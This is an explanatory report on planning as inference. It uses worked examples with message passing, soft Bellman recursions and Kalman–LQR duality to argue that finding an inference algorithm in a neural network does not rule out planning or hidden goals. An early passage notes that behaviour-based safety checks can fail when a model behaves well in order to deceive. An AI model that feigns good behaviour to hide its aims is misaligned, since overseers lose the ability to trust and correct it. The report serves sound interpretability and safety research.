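# Planning as inference, and why finding an inference algorithm in a network does not rule out planning

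## What inference, planning and agency mean here

Planning as inference is a way of choosing actions by computing probabilities. An ordinary planner searches for actions that lead to a goal. Planning as inference instead assumes that the goal was reached, for example that a traveller arrived on time, and computes which actions probably came before. The arithmetic is the same as in medical diagnosis, where a doctor works back from symptoms to an illness. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) lists several research traditions that arrived at this idea under different names.

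Planning as inference also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what a trained neural network computes internally. Finding a textbook inference algorithm in a network does not by itself show that the network has no goals.

Two studies have found evidence of inference algorithms in small networks. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of symbols generated by a branching tree. For such data, a standard algorithm called belief propagation gives the exact probability of any missing symbol. The trained networks came close to those probabilities, even on strings unlike the training data. Their attention maps, which show how much each position draws on every other, mirrored the order of the algorithm's steps. In *The Bayesian Geometry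 of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set a harder task, in which a network had to track an unseen state that changes at random and produces visible symbols. They drew new random rules for every sequence, so memorising was useless. The network's answers differed from those of the textbook "forward algorithm" by 0.018 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. They note that this is a finding about inputs and outputs.

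Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each and located an internal quantity that tracked the evidence about a hidden cause. When they altered this quantity directly, the models' predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

The argument that a network is harmless because of the algorithm it runs matters little for a network with 4,051 parameters, which nobody fears, but people would like to use it on large ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that safety measures based on behaviour can fail when a model behaves well in order to deceive. A proof of harmlessness based on the model's mechanism would not have that weakness. The research organisation LawZero is designing a system, the Scientist AI, based on the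 hope that a very capable predictor need not have goals.

### Inference

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Take two yes-or-no variables, overnight snow and a late bus, and suppose 100 winter mornings in some town turned out like this:

| | Bus late | Bus on time |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 15 | 5 |
| No snow | 16 | 64 |

Dividing each count by 100 turns the table into a joint distribution. Conditioning means fixing some of the variables and discarding every case that doesn't match. A commuter who fixes "bus late" keeps 31 mornings, 15 of them snowy, so the probability of snow rises from 20 per cent to 15/31, about 48 per cent. The new distribution (48 per cent snow, 52 per cent no snow) is the posterior. The fixed variables are the evidence, and the query consists of the evidence and the variable whose probability we want.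 Inference means computing posteriors from a model and evidence.

Evidence is whatever the query fixes, whether observed or only supposed. This calculation is the same whether the commuter is waiting for a late bus or is at home wondering what a late bus would mean.

Such tables grow fast: twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 combinations. A graphical model avoids the big table. It records which variables depend directly on which, and keeps a small table, called a factor, for each direct dependence. Add a colleague who takes the same bus. Snow affects the colleague's arrival only through the bus, so the model is a chain, snow → bus → colleague, and the joint distribution is a product of three factors:

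P(snow, bus, colleague) = P(snow) × P(bus | snow) × P(colleague | bus)

Twenty variables in a chain like this need 39 numbers.

Message passing computes posteriors in such a model without rebuilding the big table. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, explain it with a line of soldiers who want to count themselves but speak only to their neighbours. The soldier at each end says "one" to his neighbour. Each soldier who hears a number adds one and tells the result to the neighbour on his other side. The fourth soldier of ten hears "three" from the front and "six" from behind, and adds one for himself to get the total of ten.

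*Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (Pearl, 1982) introduced belief propagation, which does the same with small tables of probabilities instead of counts. For example, one table might record that the colleague is late on 80 per cent of mornings when the bus is late and on 10 per cent of other mornings. We can then fix "colleague late" and work out the probability of snow.

- The message from colleague to bus is the pair (0.8, 0.1), the probability of the evidence if the bus was late and if it was not.
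- The bus is late on 75 per cent of snowy mornings and 20 per cent of the rest. The message from bus to snow is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625 for snow, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for no snow.
- Multiplying by the starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.125 and 0.192, and rescaling these to add up to one puts the probability of snow at about 39 per cent.

That is lower than the 48 per cent above because a late colleague is weaker evidence of snow than a late bus. The answer is exact on chains and trees, but usually approximate when the graph contains loops. Course notes from MIT (2016) show that evidence barely changes the procedure. Fixing a variable adds a factor to the model, equal to 1 at the chosen value and 0 everywhere else, and message passing then runs as before.

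### Planning

The standard model of a planning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (how probable each next state is, given the present state and the action). "Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state.

The commuter is at the bus stop at 8:00 and can wait or walk. If the commuter waits, a bus comes by 8:10 with probability 0.7, and taking it gets the commuter to work on time with probability 0.9. A commuter who walks arrives on time with probability 0.5 when leaving at 8:00 and 0.2 when leaving at 8:10. The reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise.

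A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state, such as waiting at 8:00 and walking if there is still no bus at 8:10. A fixed list of actions, which Levine calls a plan as distinct from a policy, could not adapt to the missing bus. A value function gives each state a number for how good it is, counting everything that should follow. Being on the bus is worth 0.9. Being at the stop at 8:10 is worth 0.2, assuming that only walking could still work by then. At 8:00, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and walking is worth 0.5, so the best policy is to wait, and the state is worth 0.69. The calculation works backwards from the end of the journey, and each state needs only the values of the states that can come next.

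Planning, then, is selecting actions, or a rule for actions, by the outcomes that the model says they lead to.

### Agency

The word "agentic" has many definitions, some of them formal. In this report, a system is agentic if it selects outputs because of the effects they will have, favouring some outcomes over others.

We can test whether a system chooses an output because of its effects by changing those effects, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes. For example, a forecaster who publishes a 70 per cent chance of rain may keep people away from the beach, and may know this. If the number depends only on pressure and cloud, the forecaster did not choose it for its effects. If the forecaster also owns an indoor swimming pool and raises the number to attract customers, that is agency in the sense used here.

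This is close to one part of a broader account in LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). *The Scientist AI* rests agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. In its examples, an image classifier trained in the usual way, by log likelihood, has no such preference, but artificially doubling the weight on one class is enough to give it one.

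A system can model agents, compute a plan or act on a plan, and these are easy to confuse. A traffic model that predicts many drivers will leave the motorway to avoid a new toll contains a model of agents. A route app that compares routes by arrival time and displays the fastest computes a plan. A self-driving car that follows the route, and picks another when a road is closed, acts on a plan. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system with a scientific model of agents, such as humans, does not have to be an agent itself. This distinguishes the traffic model from the car, but the difference can be small. To predict which way a sensible driver will go, the traffic model may have to work out the best route, which means computing a plan.

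Under the working definition, the car is agentic and the traffic model is not. The route app is harder to classify. It plans, because it ranks routes by the effects of driving them, but it does not choose what to display by the effects of displaying it. If the app's output controlled the steering, displaying a route would make the car drive it, and the two kinds of effect would be the same. Fornasiere and colleagues use a different criterion. They call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and treat its ability to move pieces as a separate matter.

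### The argument from algorithm to harmlessness

Stated as strongly as possible, the researcher's argument goes like this.

1. The researcher has recovered the whole computation. Every output of the network comes from a known algorithm A running on a known model M, with nothing left over.
2. A is an inference algorithm. From M and the evidence it computes a posterior, exactly or within a known error.
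3. M and the evidence settle the posterior completely. Two people who agree on both must get the same number, whatever either would like to be true.
4. A system is agentic only if it selects outputs because of their effects, in favour of some outcomes over others.
5. A hidden aim that influenced the outputs would have to show up somewhere, either as a gap between the outputs and the posterior or as machinery outside A and M. Premises 1 to 3 exclude both.
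6. Therefore the network is not agentic, and no hidden aim is at work in it.

Premise 1 requires more than interpretability researchers normally establish. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) covers 151 training runs of a one-layer transformer that only had to find the largest of several numbers, and still warns that a network may contain components that look like "noise" to the person reading it. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of the whole field. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes using neural networks only for learning. Once training has found a good algorithm, researchers would extract it, rewrite it as ordinary code, formally verify the code, and run that in place of the network. Premise 1 would then be true by construction, because the algorithm would be the only part of the network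 carried over into the running system.

Premise 3 also has serious support. Bayes' rule has terms for the prior and the evidence but none for preferences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor honest when the prior, the model class and the data determine its outputs, with no role for a utility function over the effects of its answers. Such a predictor can be wrong because of bad data or too little computing power, but it does not slant its answers to influence what happens.

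### What the algorithm's name leaves open

The argument concerns a known algorithm running on a known model, and a recent theorem shows why the model must be known as well as the algorithm. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) proves that every transformer built with the sigmoid function, whether its weights are trained or random, carries out a weighted form of belief propagation on some implicit graph of variables and factors, one round per layer. A proof checker has verified the result. We therefore know that any network of this class does belief propagation before we train or inspect it, and the networks differ in the graph they do it on.

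First, the name does not specify which factors the model contains. The commuter's model included snow, a bus and a colleague. Someone could add a variable for the commuter's choice to wait or walk, and a factor that is larger when the commuter arrives on time, and message passing would work as before. Levine's tutorial similarly adds an artificial yes-or-no "optimality variable" at each time step, which is more likely to be "yes" when the reward is higher.

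A query can hold fixed an observation, such as "colleague late", or a supposition, and perhaps a wish, such as "arrived on time" when it is fixed at five to eight. The extra factor in the MIT notes, which is 1 at the chosen value and 0 elsewhere, is the same in both cases.

The name also does not specify which variable is the output. Passing messages once in each direction along a chain gives the posterior of every variable in it. A network might output the posterior for snow, which is a diagnosis, or the posterior for wait-or-walk, which someone could take as advice.

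The last factor is how the output is used. A phone might simply display a probability of 0.69, or a program might use it to order a taxi whenever the probability drops below 0.5. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe how a user could turn even their own non-agentic design into an agent. Without changing anything inside the predictor, the user could ask it what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed back what happened, and ask again.

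## Explaining a past move and choosing a future one with the same algorithm

We can check by hand, on a small problem, that the same calculation works for both diagnosis and planning. A delivery robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and makes two moves. Each move is "stay" or "right", with prior probability 1/2 each. "Stay" always leaves the robot where it is, and "right" always moves it one cell to the right.

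### A corridor with three cells

Once the final cell is fixed at 2, message passing starts at the end of the journey and works back. The message for a cell at a given moment is the probability that a robot there will finish in cell 2.

- After both moves, the message is 1 for cell 2 and 0 for the other two.
- After one move, a robot in cell 1 still finishes in cell 2 if its last move is "right", so the message for cell 1 is 1/2. A robot in cell 0 has run out of time, so the message there is 0.
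- At the start, the robot either stays in cell 0 or goes to cell 1, and the message is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

To get the posterior for the first move, we multiply each move's prior by the message of the cell it leads to. That gives 0 for "stay" and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "right". Dividing by the total, 1/4, gives "right" a posterior of 1. The second column comes from the same calculation with the final cell fixed at 1.

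| | Final cell 2 | Final cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages after two moves (cells 0, 1, 2) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Messages after one move (cells 0, 1) | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Message at the start (cell 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the first move is "right" | 1 | 1/2 |

Listing the journeys confirms this. There are four (stay–stay, stay–right, right–stay, right–right), each with probability 1/4. Only right–right ends in cell 2. Two journeys end in cell 1, and one of them begins with "right".

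Suppose a camera shows the robot in cell 2 in the evening, and a technician asks what its first move was. The answer is "right", with certainty. Now suppose it is morning, before the robot has moved, and a manager who needs it in cell 2 asks what its first move should be. The manager fixes the same variable at the same value, does the same sums and gets the same answer.

With cell 1, the technician and the manager both get 1/2, but it means different things to them. The technician doesn't know which way the robot went, and a second camera might show it. The manager has nothing to find out and can choose by coin toss, since either first move can still end in cell 1.

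The manager can toss a coin for the first move, but tossing another for the second, whose posterior is also 1/2, would produce stay–stay or right–right half the time, and the robot would miss cell 1. The manager should instead run the query again after the first move, adding the robot's present cell to the evidence. The second move must then be "right" from cell 0 and "stay" from cell 1. A posterior over actions, given the present state and the goal, is therefore a policy.

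In *A Unified View of Algorithms for Path Planning Using Probabilistic Inference* (2021), Palmieri, Pattipati and colleagues define policies this way and compute them on larger grids, including one based on a real scene with several exits. They enter a known starting cell as a forward message and a known final cell as a backward message, though in a planning problem the final cell is known only because somebody has chosen it.

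In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint calls a goal a "mental observation" of a future event. For example, a person walks past an advertisement for ice cream, pictures eating one, and infers the steps in between. The inference treats action and perception variables alike, so to get from inference to behaviour, Toussaint adds the assumption that the person carries out an action once the posterior over it is no longer uniform. The technician and the manager also differ in what they do after the inference, since the technician files the answer in a report and the manager sends it to the robot.

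### From a fixed goal to rewards

Fixing the final cell can only express a goal that the robot either reaches or misses. Levine's optimality variables extend the method to rewards of different sizes. The probability that such a variable, O, is "yes" is the exponential of the reward r for the state s and action a at that time step:

P(O = yes | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A reward of 0 makes "yes" certain, and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a reward cannot exceed 0. If some rewards are positive, we can subtract a constant from every reward to bring them all below zero. Palmieri and colleagues point out that the constant drops out when we rescale.

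We now fix every optimality variable to "yes". This multiplies each journey's prior probability by exp(r) for every step, which amounts to multiplying it by the exponential of the journey's total reward. If all journeys start out equally probable, the one with the highest total reward becomes the most probable.

The backward messages work as they did in the corridor example. We again assume that action a in state s always leads to the same next state, s′.

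1. Let β(s, a) be the probability that the present optimality variable and all later ones are "yes", given s and a. The present one contributes exp(r(s, a)), and the later ones contribute the message of the next state: β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × β(s′).
2. The message of a state is the average over actions, weighted by their priors: β(s) = Σ p(a) β(s, a).
3. Take logarithms, writing Q(s, a) for log β(s, a) and V(s) for log β(s). Step 1 becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), and step 2 becomes V(s) = log Σ p(a) exp(Q(s, a)).
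4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an action is p(a) β(s, a) / β(s), which equals p(a) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The first equation in step 3 is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for value functions. It sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. An ordinary planner would give each state the value of its best action, as the commuter did by taking the larger of 0.69 and 0.5. The second equation replaces that maximum with a "soft" maximum, to which every action contributes and the best ones contribute most. When the rewards are large, the two maximums are nearly equal. Step 4 gives the probability of each action in each state, which is a policy.

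For example, suppose the robot loses one point for each cell it finishes short of cell 2. The final messages are then exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−1) = 0.368 and 1. One step earlier they are 0.252 for cell 0 and 0.684 for cell 1, so the first move is "right" with probability 0.684 / (0.252 + 0.684) = 0.73. In logarithms, the values are −1.38 for cell 0 and −0.38 for cell 1. An ordinary planner would value them at −1 and 0. The soft values are lower because they allow for some bad moves, but the gap between the cells is the same. If the robot loses ten points per missing cell instead of one, the probability of "right" rises to 0.99995. If it loses infinitely many points for finishing anywhere except cell 2, the result is the first column of the table.

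A robot that follows this policy still makes the worse first move 27 per cent of the time. Levine explains that this is because the posterior optimises expected reward plus an entropy term, which is a bonus for keeping several actions in play. All this assumes that the outcome of each move is certain. When outcomes are random, the same recursion favours actions with a small chance of a large reward, so planning and ordinary inference can choose different actions.

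The technician can also use this version when the camera shows a pedestrian instead of a robot. The technician may assume that pedestrians like short routes to the exit and that this one is doing well by that standard, fix the optimality variables to "yes", and infer where the pedestrian walked while out of view. Researchers also run the inference in the other direction, from behaviour to goals. Toussaint's survey describes work that infers an observed person's goal, and Levine mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates rewards from behaviour.

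A reward factor inside a network could therefore describe somebody else's preferences, or no preferences at all. Palmieri and colleagues suggest filling the same factor with statistics on how often people visit each place. If a researcher found a factor that was larger for some places than for others, the larger values might mean that those places are desirable or only that people visit them often.

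### How the idea developed

Gregory Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988) is an early example of planning by inference. Influence diagrams are graphical models with extra nodes for decisions and for utilities, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is. According to Toussaint, the key step in this early work was to replace the utility with a random variable for a "success event", whose probability is proportional to the utility. Ordinary inference can then find the best decision.

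In 2003, Hagai Attias fixed a start state, a goal state and the number of steps, and used inference to compute the most probable sequence of actions between the two states. The corridor problem has the same form. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that this method requires choosing the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence does not necessarily have the highest expected reward.

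Their own method removes both problems. They treat the length of the journey as unknown and let a single yes-or-no reward arrive at its end. A journey of n steps has prior probability (1 − γ)γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a given policy, the probability that the reward is "yes" is then

Σ (1 − γ)γⁿ × (expected reward at step n) = (1 − γ) × (expected discounted return)

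The sum runs over all lengths n, and a planner normally tries to maximise the expected discounted return. Because 1 − γ is a constant, the policy that makes the reward most probable also maximises that return, even when outcomes depend on chance. The commuter's problem was already in this form, since the value of 0.69 was the probability of arriving on time.

To find the best policy, Toussaint and Storkey alternate between two steps. First, they assume that the current policy led to the reward and compute posteriors over the states and actions in between. The backward messages in this step are value functions for the current policy. Then they change the policy in each state to the action that makes the reward most probable. With exact inference, this amounts to policy iteration, a classical planning method. They tested it in a maze of 100 by 100 cells, where a fifth of all moves randomly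 went the wrong way. It produced the same policies as the classical methods wherever the agent was likely to go, and it needed less computation because it used the forward messages from the known starting cell to determine which parts of the maze to skip.

Only the first of the two steps is inference in the sense defined in the last section. Toussaint notes that the best action now depends on the actions that will follow, so a single pass of inference isn't enough and the method needs an outer loop. A researcher who found only the inference step in a network would have found a way of evaluating a policy, and would still need to look for the step that improves it.

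### Estimating a position and steering it

The link between inference and control is older for problems with continuous quantities, such as positions and forces. One such problem is keeping a boat in the middle of a channel while currents push it at random and its instruments give noisy readings of its position.

After a boat trip, an investigator with a log of the readings might look for the smallest random pushes by the current that would account for them. Before a trip, a helmsman with a list of desired positions might look for the smallest engine pushes that would keep the boat close to them. Both minimise a sum of squared misses and squared pushes. *Least-Squares State Estimation, LQR and LQ-Tracking* (2026) makes the connection explicit by identifying the optimal "control input" in the investigator's problem as the estimated disturbance.

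Toussaint and Goerick, in *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning*, use the same idea to move a robot arm. They condition the arm's motion on a desired hand position and treat the allowed error as the variance of measurement noise. As this variance shrinks to zero, the most probable motion becomes the one given by a standard robot control formula. To plan a reach, they make the variance tiny at the final step and huge at every earlier one.

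Rudolf Kalman found a different correspondence around 1960. The Kalman filter estimates a changing state from noisy readings, and Kalman and Bucy (1961) described a "Duality Principle" that lets engineers apply results about controller design directly to filters. Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, quote Kalman's steps for converting one problem into the other: transpose the matrix that carries the state forward, swap inputs and outputs, and reverse the direction of time. *Least-Squares State Estimation, LQR and LQ-Tracking* stresses that reversing time is not enough by itself.

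In general, the next state is A times the present state, plus B times the control, plus a random disturbance. A reading is C times the state, plus noise. AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*, give the equations for both problems once they have settled down. With some letters changed, they are:

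- Controller: P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA, with gain K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA
- Filter: S = D + ASAᵀ − ASCᵀ(N + CSCᵀ)⁻¹CSAᵀ, with gain L = ASCᵀ(N + CSCᵀ)⁻¹

The equations for P and S are called Riccati equations. The small ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, one whose rows have become columns. These substitutions turn the controller into the filter:

| Steering | Estimating |
|---|---|
| A, how the state carries over | Aᵀ |
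| B, how the control affects the state | Cᵀ, from how the state affects the reading |
| Q, the cost of being off target | D, the variance of the disturbances |
| R, the cost of effort | N, the variance of the sensor noise |
| P, the cost still to come | S, the variance of the estimation error |
| K, the control gain | Lᵀ, the transposed filter gain |
| Compute backwards from the last step | Compute forwards from the first step |

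For the boat, let every constant equal 1, so the matrices are plain numbers and transposing them changes nothing. Let x be the boat's distance from the middle of the channel.

The helmsman works backwards. Suppose that from the next minute on, the cost will be P times the square of the boat's distance at that time. A push u now costs u² and moves the boat to x + u, so the helmsman minimises u² + P(x + u)². The best push is u = −P/(1 + P) × x, and it brings the cost down to P/(1 + P) × x². Adding x² for the present distance gives the rule

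P now = 1 + P next / (1 + P next)

Random drift adds to the total cost, but by the same amount whatever the helmsman does, so it doesn't change the best push.

The navigator works forwards. If the estimate has variance S before a reading, the best correction moves it a fraction S/(1 + S) of the way towards the reading. This cuts the variance to S/(1 + S). Drift during the next minute then adds 1, so that

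S next = 1 + S now / (1 + S now)

Starting from 1, both rules give 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and 1.618, and stay there. The limit is the golden ratio, the positive solution of P² = P + 1. The corresponding gains are 0.5, 0.6, 0.615 and 0.618. The helmsman uses 0.5 for the last push, which has little time left to take effect. The navigator uses it for the first reading, before drift has made the position more uncertain.

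A case with a single reading shows why the numbers agree. The navigator estimates where the boat will be in a minute by multiplying the present reading by some weight w. The error is the sum of three independent parts: (1 − w) times the present position, −w times the sensor noise, and the coming drift. With all variances equal to 1, the expected squared error is (1 − w)² + w² + 1. A helmsman who is one metre off course pushes the boat back by w metres, with a penalty of w² for the effort and (1 − w)² for the remaining distance. Both are minimising the same expression, apart from the added 1, which neither can influence, so both should choose w = 1/2.

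Kim and Mehta give the general theorem for linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Under this theorem, an estimator's mean squared error equals the quantity to be minimized in a control problem that runs backwards in time. The control in that problem is the estimator's weights on the readings, with the sign reversed. *A Unified Control Theory Derivation of Discrete-Time Linear Ensemble Kalman Filters* (2026) derives the step-by-step version of the Kalman filter from a backward problem of this kind.

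Researchers have disagreed about how far this duality extends. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) sets the two Riccati equations side by side and states that their correspondence does not extend beyond the LQG case, meaning linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov had already proposed an alternative that does extend beyond this case. It turns costs into probabilities through an exponential, as the optimality variables do, but only some control problems then have a counterpart in estimation. Kim and Mehta reply that Kalman's own duality can be extended, and that the obstacle was the reversal of time, because information from readings accumulates forwards while the dual problem runs backwards.

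Chang and Mehta (2025), in *Dual Filter*, extend the duality to hidden Markov models, the setting from the last section with an unseen state and visible symbols. They rewrite the prediction of the next symbol as an optimal control problem whose "control" is the weight on each past symbol, and they derive an algorithm with layers much like a transformer's. Because this algorithm only predicts symbols, finding an optimal-control algorithm inside a network would not be enough to conclude that the network was steering anything, either.

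### Telling a filter from a controller

Suppose a researcher finds the number 0.618 in a network that deals with the boat. It could be the gain of a filter, which multiplies the difference between a reading and the predicted reading by the gain and adds the result to the estimate. If the reading is two metres to the right of the prediction, the estimate moves 1.24 metres to the right. The number could also be the gain of a controller, which multiplies the boat's estimated distance from the middle by the gain and sends the result to the engine. If the boat is two metres too far right, the engine pushes it 1.24 metres to the left.

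The direction of time would help distinguish planning from inference only if the network ran one of the recursions while operating. If the network only stores the settled gain, nothing in it shows whether that gain would be calculated forward or backward in time.

In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) show that a transformer that estimates a system's state needs only small changes to control that system. They construct by hand a transformer with one attention block whose estimates can be made as close as desired to the Kalman filter's at all times. To turn it into a controller, they multiply the estimate by a control gain, output the result as the action, and add a term to the filter for the action's effect on the state. The proof is harder for the controller because an error in the estimate changes the action, which changes the next state and the next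 reading. They prove that the states can still be kept as close as desired to those under the best LQG controller. A researcher could look for the extra term in a network, since a filter that only estimates the state doesn't need to predict the effects of its own output.

Goel and Bartlett chose the weights themselves, but Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, prove a result about trained networks. With enough data, a two-layer linear network that learns only to predict future readings from past readings and control inputs comes to hold the Kalman filter's state estimates in its hidden layer. The network is never given the state or the equations that govern it during training.

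These estimates match only up to an invertible change of coordinates, which makes the gain hard to recognise. For example, a hidden unit might store the boat's position in feet while the readings and the engine use metres. The filter gain into that unit would then be 2.03, and the control gain out of it would be 0.19. The researcher would not find 0.618 or see that the two gains are equal when everything is in metres.

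A network can have control inputs among its variables without being a controller. In one experiment in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), a transformer received control inputs along with the readings from a linear system, and its predictions resembled those of a Kalman filter. The transformer only predicted what would follow from inputs that the experimenters had drawn at random.

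AL-Sunni and colleagues trained a transformer with about 204,000 parameters to imitate the best LQG controllers for 15 simulated systems, including a pendulum and several robot arms. At each step, the network receives the last 20 readings, the costs and the noise levels, but not the system's equations, and returns a control action. Its median excess cost over the best controller was 0.4 per cent on those 15 systems, and 1.0 per cent on 13 others after a few minutes of further training for each.

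AL-Sunni and colleagues also show that the best action is very nearly a weighted sum of recent readings, with weights that combine the filter gain and the control gain. A network can therefore control a system well without holding a separate state estimate that a researcher could find. For the boat, the sum sent to the engine has weights of −0.382, 0.090 and −0.021 on the last three readings. A filter that only predicts a drifting boat's position, perhaps for display on a screen, also computes a weighted sum, with weights of 0.618, 0.236 and 0.090.

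## A gamble that separates planning from ordinary inference

In the corridor example, every move had a certain outcome, and the technician and the manager got the same answer. Their answers can differ when outcomes are random. A researcher might therefore hope to rule out planning by identifying a network's algorithm precisely enough to tell whether it carries out planning or ordinary inference.

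### The courier and the mountain pass

A courier can take the ring road, which always makes the parcel one hour late, or a mountain pass. Half the time the pass is open and the parcel arrives on time. Otherwise the courier turns back and the parcel is ten hours late. If each hour of delay counts as −1, the ring road scores −1 and the pass scores 0 or −10, for an average of −5. A planner who cares about the average delay takes the ring road.

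To write this as inference, suppose the customer leaves a good review with probability exp(reward), so that the review acts like one of Levine's optimality variables. The probability is 1 for a parcel on time, 0.368 for one an hour late and 0.00005 for one ten hours late. Suppose also that 2,000 couriers each choose their route by coin toss.

- The 1,000 couriers on the ring road get 368 good reviews.
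- Of the 1,000 who try the pass, 500 find it open and get 500 good reviews. The other 500 get practically none.

Of the 868 good reviews, 500 went to couriers who took the pass, so exact conditioning on a good review gives the pass a probability of 0.576.

When a clerk reads a good review and wonders which way the parcel came, 0.576 is the correct probability that it came over the pass. That number would be a bad guide for a dispatcher who wants a good review tomorrow, because sending couriers over the pass with that probability would make parcels 3.3 hours late on average. The average delay under the posterior is only 0.42 hours, since almost every courier who took the pass and got a good review had found it open. Conditioning on a good review changes the probabilities of the routes, but it also raises the probability that the pass was open, which the dispatcher cannot control.

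The error enters through the backward message. When outcomes are random, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E is the average over possible next states. For the pass this gives log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = −0.69, which beats −1. One good outcome dominates the average, however bad the other is. Levine explains the result as an assumption that the agent has some control over its surroundings and pays a penalty for using it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference. That is fair to the dispatcher's problem, but in the clerk's problem the same optimism is just Bayes' rule.

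Levine's remedy is to hold the odds at their true values and let only the choice of route vary. The value of an action then contains a plain average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The pass is now worth −5 and the ring road −1, so the ring road gets a probability of exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−5)) = 0.982. This is still a form of approximate inference, called structured variational inference, which looks for the distribution closest to the posterior among those of a restricted form. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) applies the same restriction and notes that without it the inferred transitions shift towards high-value states.

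### Two doors and no luck

Planning and ordinary inference can also give different answers when no outcome is random. A visitor chooses door A or door B, and then one of the two rooms behind it. Each room has a weight, which is again the probability that the optimality variable is "yes". Both rooms behind door A have weight 0.6. One room behind door B has weight 1 and the other has weight 0.

If the second choice is a coin toss, door A has an average weight of 0.6 and door B has 0.5. The posterior for door A is 0.6/1.1 = 0.545. A visitor who can also choose the room should take door B and enter the better room, which gives 1.

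The sum over rooms treats the visitor's later choice as if it were still random. Running the query again behind the first door, as the manager did in the corridor, corrects the second choice, but by then the visitor has already made the first. Replacing the sum over later choices with a maximum solves this problem.

That remedy does nothing for the courier, who makes only one choice, and −0.69 is still more than −1. Holding the odds fixed does nothing for the visitor, who faces no odds. The two corrections are separate, and a planner who wants the best average result needs both:

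| | Infer the odds along with the choices | Hold the odds at their true values |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over choices | Pass 0.576, door A 0.545 | Pass 0.018, door A 0.545 |
| Take the best choice | Pass, door B | Ring road, door B |

### Five kinds of inference and one common score

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers have used the name "planning as inference" for several different computations. To compare them, they write each one as a search for the best distribution q over whole journeys, meaning sequences of states x and actions a. The score of a candidate q is

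(1/λ) × (−energy + entropy)

The energy term is the same for every type. It is the negative of the average, under q, of the log-probability of each transition plus λ times the reward. We set the risk parameter λ to 1 for now. The entropy term measures how spread out some part of q is. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69.

The types differ only in the entropy term. In the table, x′ is the next state, N is the number of actions, and H(a | x) is the entropy of the action given the state. The entropy terms are for one time step, with the starting state known. The last two columns give the best achievable score in our two examples.

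| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy term | Courier | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Sum over all journeys | H(x′, a \| x) | −0.14 | 0.79 |
| Planning | Best policy, summing over outcomes | H(x′ \| x, a) | −0.69 | 0 |
| Marginal MAP | Best fixed list of actions, summing over outcomes | H(x′, a \| x) − H(a) | −0.69 | 0 |
| MAP | Single best journey | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Marginal, uniform prior on actions | Average over action lists | H(x′, a \| x) − log N | −0.83 | −0.60 |

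MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the most probable combination of values. Marginal MAP finds the most probable values of some variables after summing over the rest.

Their first theorem justifies the name "planning" for the second row. It states that the highest score with this entropy term equals

(1/λ) × log of the largest average of exp(λ × total reward) that any policy can achieve

and that the best policy is q(a | x), the action probabilities in the winning distribution. The score is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The proof starts from ordinary marginal inference in a model that already contains some policy. Choosing the policy that maximises the result makes it equal to q(a | x), and the policy's entropy then cancels out of the score.

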